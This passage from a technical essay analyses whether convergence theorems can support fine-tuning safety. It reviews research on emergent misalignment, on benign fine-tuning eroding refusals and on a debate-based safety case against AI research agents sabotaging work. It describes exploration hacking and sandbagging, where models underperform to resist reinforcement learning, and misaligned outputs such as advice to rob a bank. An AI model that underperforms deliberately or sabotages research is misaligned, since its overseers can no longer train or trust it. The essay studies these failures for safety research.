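Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a global minimum with zero loss. Writing r for w₁ + w₂ − 1, the gradient is (r, r), so ½‖∇L‖² = r² = 2L and the PL condition holds everywhere with μ = 2. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is also 2 everywhere, so β = 2. These are ideal conditions for a convergence theorem. With a step size of ½, gradient descent reaches a global minimum in one step from any starting point.

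| Start | End | Training loss at the end | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, −3) | (3.5, −2.5) | 0 | 3.5 |

The gradient always points along (1, 1), so training never changes the difference w₁ − w₂. That difference is 0 in the first run and 6 in the second, and it determines the output on (1, 0).

Adding a small weight-decay penalty, such as 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), makes the minimum unique, and both runs then converge to about (0.4975, 0.4975). But the convergence guarantee becomes much weaker, because μ falls from 2 to 0.01. Only the penalty acts on w₁ − w₂, so with the same step size, reducing this difference from 6 to 0.06 takes about 920 steps.

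### How far training moves

Each run in the example ended at the minimum closest to its starting point. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) explain in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* that gradient descent does this in any linear regression with more parameters than examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the parameters never move in directions that leave the outputs on the training data unchanged.

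This matters for fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model that developers may already have tested. If training stays close to that model, it may preserve most of the model's behaviour.

The PL condition does limit how far training can move. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2019), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, give a short proof for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖ and the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖². By the chain rule, √(L − L*) falls at rate

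‖∇L‖²/(2√(L − L*))

The PL condition implies √(L − L*) ≤ ‖∇L‖/√(2μ), so this rate is at least √(μ/2)‖∇L‖. For each unit of distance travelled, √(L − L*) therefore falls by at least √(μ/2). It starts at √(L₀ − L*), where L₀ is the initial loss, and cannot go below zero, so

distance travelled ≤ √(2(L₀ − L*)/μ)

In the example, L₀ = ½ and μ = 2, so the bound is √0.5, or about 0.707, which is exactly the distance from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). For gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/β, the bound is twice as large.

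The bound also helps when the PL inequality holds only locally. If the inequality holds in a ball around the starting point, and the ball's radius exceeds the bound, training cannot leave the ball.

Like the convergence rate, the bound depends on μ. If the initial excess loss is 2, gradient flow can travel at most 6.3 when μ = 0.1, but up to 2,000 when μ = 10⁻⁶. If the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model have a typical size of 0.02, its parameter vector has a length of about 1,700, so a bound of 2,000 would allow training to replace the pretrained model entirely. The bound is mainly useful before a run, because developers can measure how far the parameters moved once it is over.

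In nonlinear models, training may not reach the nearest minimum. Smoothness and the PL condition guarantee only that gradient flow travels at most √(β/μ) times the distance to that minimum, or about 32 times for β = 100 and μ = 0.1. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a similar bound for squared loss, with the factor s_max/s_min, where s_max and s_min bound the singular values of J, the matrix of output derivatives, near the starting point. Their theorem also requires J to change little in that region. In practice, gradient flow can end at a solution almost as close as the nearest one. For the model with output w₁w₂ and target 1, gradient flow from (2, 0) ends 0.489 from its starting point, while the nearest solution is 0.487 from it.

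A small change in the parameters preserves behaviour only if the outputs are not very sensitive to them. In the linear example, the output on (1, 0) cannot change by more than the distance the parameters move. The second run started with an output of 3, so it had to end between about 2.3 and 3.7. Staying close to the start preserves predictions whether or not they are good, and in this run it preserved a poor one. In a language model, a small move in a sensitive direction could change behaviour a lot.

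### Drift into safety-sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bend towards such directions. Suppose a model has a skill such as refusing dangerous requests. They measure the skill's sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small parameter changes alter the probabilities of the model's answers. Their argument has three conditions:

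- **Low-rank sensitivity:** the skill depends strongly on only a few directions. The Fisher matrix has a few eigenvalues of at least λ, and the rest add up to almost zero.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds. If H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, the component of Hg in those directions, weighted by the square root of the Fisher matrix, has length at least γ.

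After a short time t, gradient flow has moved the parameters by

−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions because of the second condition. The second term contributes a displacement that grows with t² because of the third condition. The damage to the skill grows with the square of this displacement, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

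This can happen even when the PL condition holds and the path is short. For example, a model with two parameters, x and s, could have fine-tuning loss ½x² + ½xs + ½s² − x and safety loss 50s², so that safety depends only on s. At the start, (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step leaves s unchanged. But the minimum is at x = 4/3 and s = −2/3, where the safety loss is about 22. The PL condition holds everywhere with μ = ½, and the distance bound is only 1.63. Early in training, s is about −t²/4 and the safety loss is about 3t⁴. This growth stops as training converges, so the fourth-power law can describe only the early part of a run.

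The proof by Springer and colleagues does not establish that the degradation is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, as they claim, because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Replacing the example's safety loss, 50s², with 50(s + x²/4)² leaves the curvature at the start unchanged, and all three conditions still hold. But the damage then grows only as t⁶, because the path almost follows the curved valley where the safety loss is zero. An appendix adds a requirement that would exclude this case, but the t³ term remains.

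The theory also assumes that the original model is optimal, so its answers for each skill have exactly the intended probabilities. The appendix weakens this assumption but still implies that no small parameter change could improve the skill to first order. Real safety training is imperfect, so fine-tuning could make a model safer or less safe from the first step.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the argument by fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives some of the average scores.

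| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on 100 harmless mathematics problems made it much more willing to answer harmful requests. But the LLaMA model fine-tuned with LoRA on the same problems was unaffected, and so was the one trained on dialogue summaries. These two results contradict the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

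Springer and colleagues also found that the Fisher matrix had a few dominant eigenvalues, as the first condition requires. But they estimated it from only 100 completions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If each completion supplied one gradient, the matrix could have had at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of the model.

Their overlap score measures how much the finished weight update lies in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, it separated most harmful datasets from the benign ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relation. Calculating the score requires fine-tuning the model first. They did not measure the curvature coupling, which they consider too computationally demanding, or test whether damage grows with t⁴. The experiments show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but don't establish whether curvature is the reason.

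### One pretrained model, 100 outcomes

Fine-tuning runs with similar scores on their own task can differ sharply on other tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

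On new MNLI examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues also used HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, where the subject and object swap places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Guessing would give 50%.

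McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this. It reports that the models that did relatively well on examples where the shortcut fails lie in a separate basin of the loss from the models that used the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues compared accuracies instead of training losses, so the losses may not have been exactly equal. Still, neither the MNLI score nor the shared pretrained model was enough to predict whether a run would learn the shortcut.

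In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately produced bad solutions by training image classifiers first on randomly labelled images, then on the correct labels. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every run included in these averages.

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after random labels |
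|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

With plain training, the network moved 0.21 times the length of the final parameter vector from the bad start, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. The shorter distance was a bad sign here, because the network changed just enough to fit the correct labels and kept much of what it had learned from the random labels.

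After the bad start, momentum alone raised test accuracy from 56% to 89%. Unlike weight decay and augmentation, momentum does not change the loss function, so the minima were the same and training reached a better one. A theorem that guarantees only a low training loss would not distinguish between the two outcomes.

The bad starting point, a network trained on random labels, was artificial, and standard training methods escaped it. A pretrained language model is a much better starting point, but it may have unwanted traits that the fine-tuning data neither reveals nor corrects. A short fine-tuning run could leave those traits in place.

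### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more worrying kind of generalization, known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when they trained on secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

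A model could fit the examples of insecure code by writing insecure code only when asked for code, or by becoming malicious in general. The data contain only coding requests, so training does not directly penalize the second solution.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained GPT-4o on each set with three random seeds and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Both obviously and subtly wrong advice caused broad misalignment, but correct advice did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

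Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The reward eventually reached its ceiling in all but one of the settings, and the models became increasingly misaligned on prompts outside the training task.

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found that different harmful fine-tunes converge towards a shared direction for general misalignment, and argued that the general solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one. If so, the two solutions do not have equal loss, and a stronger convergence guarantee would favour the general one, much as it favours a degenerate optimum.

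Pre-training may explain why the general solution is so easy to reach. Wang and colleagues identified features inside GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned characters and become more active after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the pre-training documents that matched these features included stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every fine-tuned model studied.

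If pre-training has already created such features, fine-tuning needs only a small update to strengthen them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in their review of earlier work that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can be enough. Staying close to the pretrained model would then offer little protection. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalize so broadly.

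### Whether other minima are easy to reach

The BERT experiment might suggest that a different training run would often avoid the misaligned solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned on other questions, and recorded the largest alignment advantage on a 100-point scale.

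With 24 test questions, the advantage was as large as 19 points, but it shrank with more questions. On the largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Lower training loss generally came with worse alignment, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

In this setting, training loss predicted behaviour on new questions well, though the behaviour was bad. This is evidence against the idea that runs with equal loss usually behave very differently. However, the experiment varied only the schedule, on one model and one dataset, so other changes might still lead to a better solution. A broad set of questions could also miss a shortcut like BERT's, which appeared only on specially designed examples.

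An average can hide such differences. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often had very different rates of the individual behaviours. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so the results do not show how much two runs of the same model on the same data would differ.

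Further training can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues used about 200 benign examples to restore good behaviour in a model trained on insecure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which, after later benign fine-tuning, misalignment no longer appeared on general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. Two models could therefore perform equally well on the benign training data and a standard safety test, yet behave differently on those prompts.

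Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give another reason to be cautious about quick repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths were similar.

### Theorems about which minimum training selects

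A theorem would give more assurance if it identified the solution training reaches and allowed developers to calculate what that solution does on new inputs. For linear models with squared loss, such a result exists. Because training ends at the nearest solution, the final output on a new input is

output at the start + kᵀK⁻¹(y − F)

where F holds the initial outputs on the training data, y the targets and K the tangent kernel. The vector k holds the inner products between the gradient of the new output and those of the training outputs. In the two-parameter example, k = 1, K = 2 and y − F = 1, so training adds 0.5 to the output on (1, 0). This gives 0.5 for the first run and 3.5 for the second, as before.

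The same formula would predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour if training used squared loss and the outputs changed linearly with the parameters, as they roughly did on some of the RoBERTa-base tasks.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove their theorem for nonlinear models and apply it to generalized linear models, low-rank matrix regression and shallow networks. Fine-tuning a language model usually doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the loss is usually cross-entropy and there are often more outputs to fit than trainable parameters. The kernel proof of the PL condition fails there for the same reasons. Adding data also enlarges the region where the theorem's conditions must hold.

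Even where the theorem applies, it limits only how far away the solution can be. For the two nearly identical examples from earlier, whose kernel has eigenvalues of about 2.005 and 0.005, the factor s_max/s_min is about 20. A solution 20 times as far away as the nearest one could behave quite differently.

Under cross-entropy loss, a model that fits its data perfectly has no finite minimum, so training cannot converge to the nearest one. Suppose the two-parameter model uses w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ as the logit for a yes-or-no answer, and the correct answer to (1, 1) is yes. Training still leaves w₁ − w₂ unchanged, but w₁ + w₂ grows without limit. The table gives the probability of answering yes to the new input (1, 0).

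| Training loss | Starting from (0, 0) | Starting from (−3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 33% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 98% |

In the limit, both runs give the same answer to the new input, but with a step size of 1, reaching the lower loss takes about 500,000 steps. A developer who stopped at a loss of 0.01 would get opposite answers from the two models. A useful selection theorem for language models would therefore also have to cover the parameters at the step where training stops.

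## Safety arguments that rely on convergence

Developers can also use convergence as one premise in a larger argument that a model is safe. A safety case based on debate fails if training has not converged. The argument in a paper on repairing harmful fine-tuning depends on convergence much less, because it rests on direct measurements of safety, and the paper's convergence theorem is only an attempt to explain those measurements.

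### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describe it as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results.

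The agent's work may be too complex for people to check directly, so the developer trains it through debate. Two AI debaters argue over an answer, a human or a model imitating one picks the winner, and reinforcement learning rewards the debaters accordingly. The argument then makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
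3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

In an equilibrium, neither debater can raise its expected reward by changing only its own policy. In a local equilibrium, neither can do so with a small change. The first claim corresponds to reaching a global minimum, but the PL theorem does not cover it, because the theorem applies to a single loss and debate has two players with opposing rewards. Such players can circle a solution without approaching it, as in the earlier example where one player maximizes xy and the other minimizes it.

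Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Proposed evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof | Does not show that training finds them |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look reasonable | Rewards can level off without an equilibrium |
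| The local equilibrium is approximately global | Fast algorithms for tabular games, and exploration guarantees | Debate is not a tabular game, and nobody knows how to obtain the guarantees |

Diminishing returns are weaker evidence of convergence in a game than in ordinary training. If two players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to beat each other's latest habit, each can keep winning half the time without either settling on a strategy. A better test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the second debater's reward rises substantially, the pair was not at an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest a version of this test for a different purpose.

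The result on tabular games applies when a computer can list every strategy separately. In that case, the time needed to find an equilibrium grows only in proportion to the size of the table. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so nobody could write down the table for even a single turn of debate. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak and acknowledge that they have no good evidence against stochastic gradient descent stopping at a local minimum.

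### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is the most important obstacle to a global equilibrium, though they call this "mostly a hunch". In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain high-reward behaviour so that training will not reinforce it. Their argument therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not missing much higher rewards from behaviour it has not tried.

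The need arises even when the model is not acting strategically. Suppose the best answer to a question has a probability of one in a billion. A training run that samples ten million answers has about a 1% chance of producing it. In the inequality for policy gradients described earlier, the quantity that replaces μ is then at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for rewards between 0 and 1. Training would appear to have converged whether the model was avoiding the answer or had never happened to sample it.

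*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models fine-tuned to underperform can resist later reinforcement learning on selected tasks while doing well on related ones.

Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to obtain a guarantee. A developer could sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward better exploration would bring, or train a separate model to predict this. They expect a solution will also require new methods for examining a model's internals.

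An advantage of this approach is that the developer only has to determine whether the model could have earned a much higher reward, without defining or detecting scheming. But this helps only if the reward is trustworthy. If the reward is flawed like the one in the earlier RLHF example, better exploration would find the exploit sooner.

### Errors in the other claims

The second claim requires the best-scoring behaviour to be honest, and Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. They compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. They must then show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are true. Either step could fail. Some truths come from experience and are hard to defend step by step, and a false conclusion can look valid if a term changes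 its meaning between subclaims.

Honest answers may also be insufficient. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still disclose, through the transcript, information they should withhold.

The third and fourth claims use an average error rate, so it matters how the errors are distributed. Suppose ε is 0.001, the agent takes 10,000 actions in each work period, and effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent then makes ten errors per period on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in one period is below 10⁻¹⁸. But 1,000 errors in one period and none in the other 99 would give the same average.

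Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by training the agent continuously and resetting its data centre after each period. They also restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. If a single bad action could be catastrophic, even a proven error rate of 0.001 would not be enough. They conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### What researchers have proved about debate since

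The sketch relied on a forthcoming protocol to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. In one such argument, a dishonest debater might claim that a large number is prime, then split this into claims that it has no divisor in each of several ranges. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but finding a divisor may be infeasible, so the honest debater may be unable to say which claim is false.

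*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until the subclaims are simple enough for a human to judge. The prover earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, so it gains little from a hidden flaw that neither debater can locate.

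The protocol can accept a true claim only if the argument for it is stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most δ, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most sδ, where s is the stability constant. Suppose a majority of nine subclaims decides the main claim, and six are true. At least two of the six must change to overturn the result, so s = 3. If only five are true, one change is enough, so s = 5.

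Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every sufficiently close approximate equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The numbers show how close it must be. With s = 3 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem divides ε by 3⁶ = 729. To guarantee 95% accuracy:

- Each debater's average reward must be within about 0.000014 of the best it could get, when the reward in the final round can be as large as 1.
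- Except on about one question in 73,000, the prover must know the answers to all the subclaims. Stability must hold equally often.
- For a question of 1,000 bits, the proof allows the estimator about 10²³ operations, apart from constant factors. Many of these may involve consulting the prover.

The last figure is an upper bound, and a real estimator might need far less. But the theorem covers only the first subclaim in the safety case, that suitable debaters exist, and part of the second claim. It assumes that training reaches the equilibrium.

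The proof uses a convergence theorem for gradient descent, but only to show that a good estimator exists. Each step of the descent requires knowing the true answers, which would take exponential computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this version of gradient descent "cannot be run". Readers could easily mistake the proof for a result about training because it uses gradient descent.

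They also suggest that a developer can tell from the prover's average reward whether training succeeded. However, their upper limit on a dishonest prover's reward assumes a sufficiently good estimator. If the estimator is poorly trained, a dishonest prover might earn as much as an honest one. The test therefore requires evidence that the estimator's training succeeded.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. A safety case written between the two versions could have cited a theorem whose proof was wrong.

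*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the protocol with one that has stronger guarantees. The second debater can either show that the first debater's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose a subclaim to examine. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. In the example with s = 3 and five levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/243. About 1,100 debates give a 99% chance of exposing it, while checking the full tree would require judging 59,049 subclaims.

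Li and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium is much easier to train for. This is plausible, because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other. But it doesn't solve the exploration problem, which arises even without an opponent.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier theory largely ignored learning, and constructs a case in which debaters appear to succeed but learn the wrong answer. The case has one question with two possible answers, and the first debater can support either answer with one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the correct verdict if the first debater uses one of these arguments, but adopts the second debater's answer if it uses the other. The first debater keeps its current answer and argument until it loses.

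If the second debater repeats the first one's answer, the first has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer that never loses. On average, the first debater loses at most 1.5 rounds, however long training lasts, but gives the wrong answer in at least a quarter of rounds. A developer who looked only at the first debater's losses would conclude that training had succeeded. The standard objective permits this because, in the worst case, the second debater loses every round whatever it does. Rewarding the second debater for winning the rounds it could have won fixes the problem in this example, but Lechner and colleagues give another example in which debaters with the improved objective are wrong half the time.

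They also found that debate can magnify judges' mistakes. For some problems, k wrong verdicts force a number of wrong answers proportional to k × D, where D is the number of mistakes that even the best learner might make with a perfect judge. Buhl and colleagues expected random errors by judges to cancel out during training. The new result is about worst cases, so their assumption may still hold for typical debates, but a developer would have to test it.

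The institute's research agenda treats learning as an open problem. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* warns that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a call for research proposals, covers models that withhold capabilities during training. UK AISI has since announced the first 60 projects funded by a £27 million programme, whose fields include learning theory. Such work may provide the missing evidence for the first claim, but the results so far mostly concern what happens at equilibrium.

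### Repairing a model with one refusal

The second argument starts with an experiment. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples and then on a single refusal. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
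| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair used ten examples on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer. It barely affected the models' performance on other tasks. It also worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples and when the harmful behaviour appeared only in response to a hidden trigger.

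This is strong evidence that the method restores roughly the original level of refusals. But that level was not always good, and the repaired Mistral model still answered about one in six harmful requests. Even a model that answered none of 330 harmful requests could still answer up to about 0.9% of similar ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried different refusals on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Topic of the single refusal | Harmful requests answered after the repair |
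|---|---|
| General security rules | 0.0% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate and violence | 12.4% |
| Personal financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malicious software | 16.4% |

A convergence theorem guarantees that the loss on the chosen refusal becomes small, but it doesn't cover how the model responds to other requests. A model could reach a low loss by refusing only that one prompt, by refusing harmful requests in general, or by refusing everything, and the guarantee is the same in each case. Something like the last outcome occurred in a related experiment, when Zhang and colleagues applied the safety correction directly to the weights and made it too strong. The model began to refuse harmless requests.

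To explain why one refusal affects so many prompts, they compared its gradient with the average gradient over a set of refusals. The main directions overlapped by 75% to 94%. The overlap matters because, under the linear approximation, a training example changes another output in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. But the overlap measure ignores sign, so a gradient and its exact opposite would overlap by 100%, even though a step along one would undo a step along the other. The measured refusal rates are therefore better evidence of generalization than the overlap is.

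### The theorem in Safety at One Shot

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem of "dimension-free global convergence". It makes two assumptions:

- The PL inequality holds at every step of training.
- Near each step, a matrix with largest eigenvalue at most β and effective rank at most ρ bounds the Hessian.

With a step size of 1/(βρ), each step then removes at least a fraction μ/(βρ) of the excess loss, whatever the number of parameters.

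The proof is correct, but the low-rank assumption makes its guarantee worse. The ordinary PL theorem already allows a step size of 1/β and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With β = 100, μ = 0.1 and ρ = 20, the new theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in about 138,000 steps, while the ordinary one guarantees it in about 6,900. Zhang and colleagues took the rank assumption from the theorem about MeZO, which depends on it because MeZO moves in random directions. They use exact gradients, so the assumption has no benefit.

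The theorem also doesn't explain why the repair is so fast. Training for ten epochs on one example means ten steps. Since μ cannot exceed β, the theorem never guarantees that a step removes more than a fraction 1/ρ of the excess loss. If ρ were 20, up to 60% of the excess loss could remain after ten steps, even under the best conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that training converged within ten epochs for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their experiment supports the claim that speed does not depend on model size better than the theorem does.

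The evidence for the rank assumption is also about the wrong matrix. Zhang and colleagues showed that a few directions account for most of the gradient of each weight matrix, but the theorem needs the Hessian to have a low effective rank. The gradient can have low rank even when the Hessian does not. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W. The gradient is W itself, so it has rank 1 if W does. But the loss curves equally in all 16.8 million directions, so the Hessian's effective rank is 16.8 million.

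Short examples also tend to produce low-rank gradients regardless of their content, so a low rank is not specific to safety. The gradient of a weight matrix is the sum of one rank-1 term per token, so a 40-token example gives a gradient of rank at most 40.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the PL condition. They also describe L* as the loss at convergence, which can make the condition appear to hold at a poor local minimum. The case for the method would be just as strong without the theorem.

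### The dispute about optimal behaviour

Both arguments belong to a longer dispute about whether an optimal model's behaviour is a useful guide to how a trained model will behave. Alex Turner, who proved theorems with colleagues about when optimal policies seek power, defended reasoning from optimal behaviour in an online exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Turner argued that developers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, at least in tabular problems. If a proposal would be unsafe at the optimum, its defenders should have a strong explanation of why realistic training would stop somewhere safer. Optimal behaviour is also easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is a natural place to start.

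Ngo replied that the proofs do not apply to neural networks, and that nobody could compute the optimal policy for anything like the real world. An optimal tabular policy is like a complete list of answers, while a trained network has learned limited skills that may generalize differently. One can know a lot about a strong game-playing system without knowing how to play the game perfectly.

Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error. Turner still thought the power-seeking theorems were informative about the goals a model might use in its internal planning, rather than about optimal policies for a reward.

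Ngo's objection is stronger against using the optimum to predict what a model will do than against using it to find faults in an objective. Developers benefit from knowing about DPO's degenerate optima even if training rarely reaches them, because they can change the loss or look for early signs of the problem. Finding that the optimum is safe gives much less assurance, since training may end elsewhere.

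Maier and colleagues argue more generally against inferring the properties of a trained model from its objective. They define the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, which says that the trained model is the best possible function for the stated objective on the whole population of cases. They conclude that this assumption almost surely fails, because approximation, estimation and optimization errors are never all exactly zero.

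A fine-tuned model that falls short of the exact optimum violates the assumption that training reaches it, but this proves little by itself. A model with an excess loss of 0.000000001 would also violate the assumption, and a convergence theorem normally guarantees only that training comes close to the optimum. The safety argument depends on how large the errors are and whether they affect safety.

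The more important argument concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being reliable once it becomes a target. Suppose that the true quality of possible models, meaning how well they do what developers want, follows a standard normal distribution, and that the training score usually equals true quality. One model in a million has a flaw that adds 100 to its score and is unrelated to its true quality. Among the top 1% of models by score, the average true quality is about 2.7, well above the overall average of 0. Among the top one in a million, nearly all have the flaw, so the average true quality is about 0, no better than if the models had been picked at random.

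Maier and colleagues cite theorems showing that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in the score are, compared with very large values of the true goal. In the worst cases, further optimization makes the true outcome steadily worse. Because developers cannot measure this in advance, Maier and colleagues recommend limiting optimization by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. They consider the worst cases a plausible default for general-purpose AI. That claim goes further than the theorems, because not knowing when further optimization becomes harmful does not show that it will happen soon.

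The recommendation to stop training early conflicts with the debate safety case, which requires training to come very close to an equilibrium. Stopping early gives up the guarantee if the judges reliably reward honesty, but if they have an exploitable weakness, training closer to the equilibrium makes the debaters more likely to find it. A developer therefore has to establish how reliable the reward is before deciding whether convergence is desirable.

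### The evidence in other safety cases

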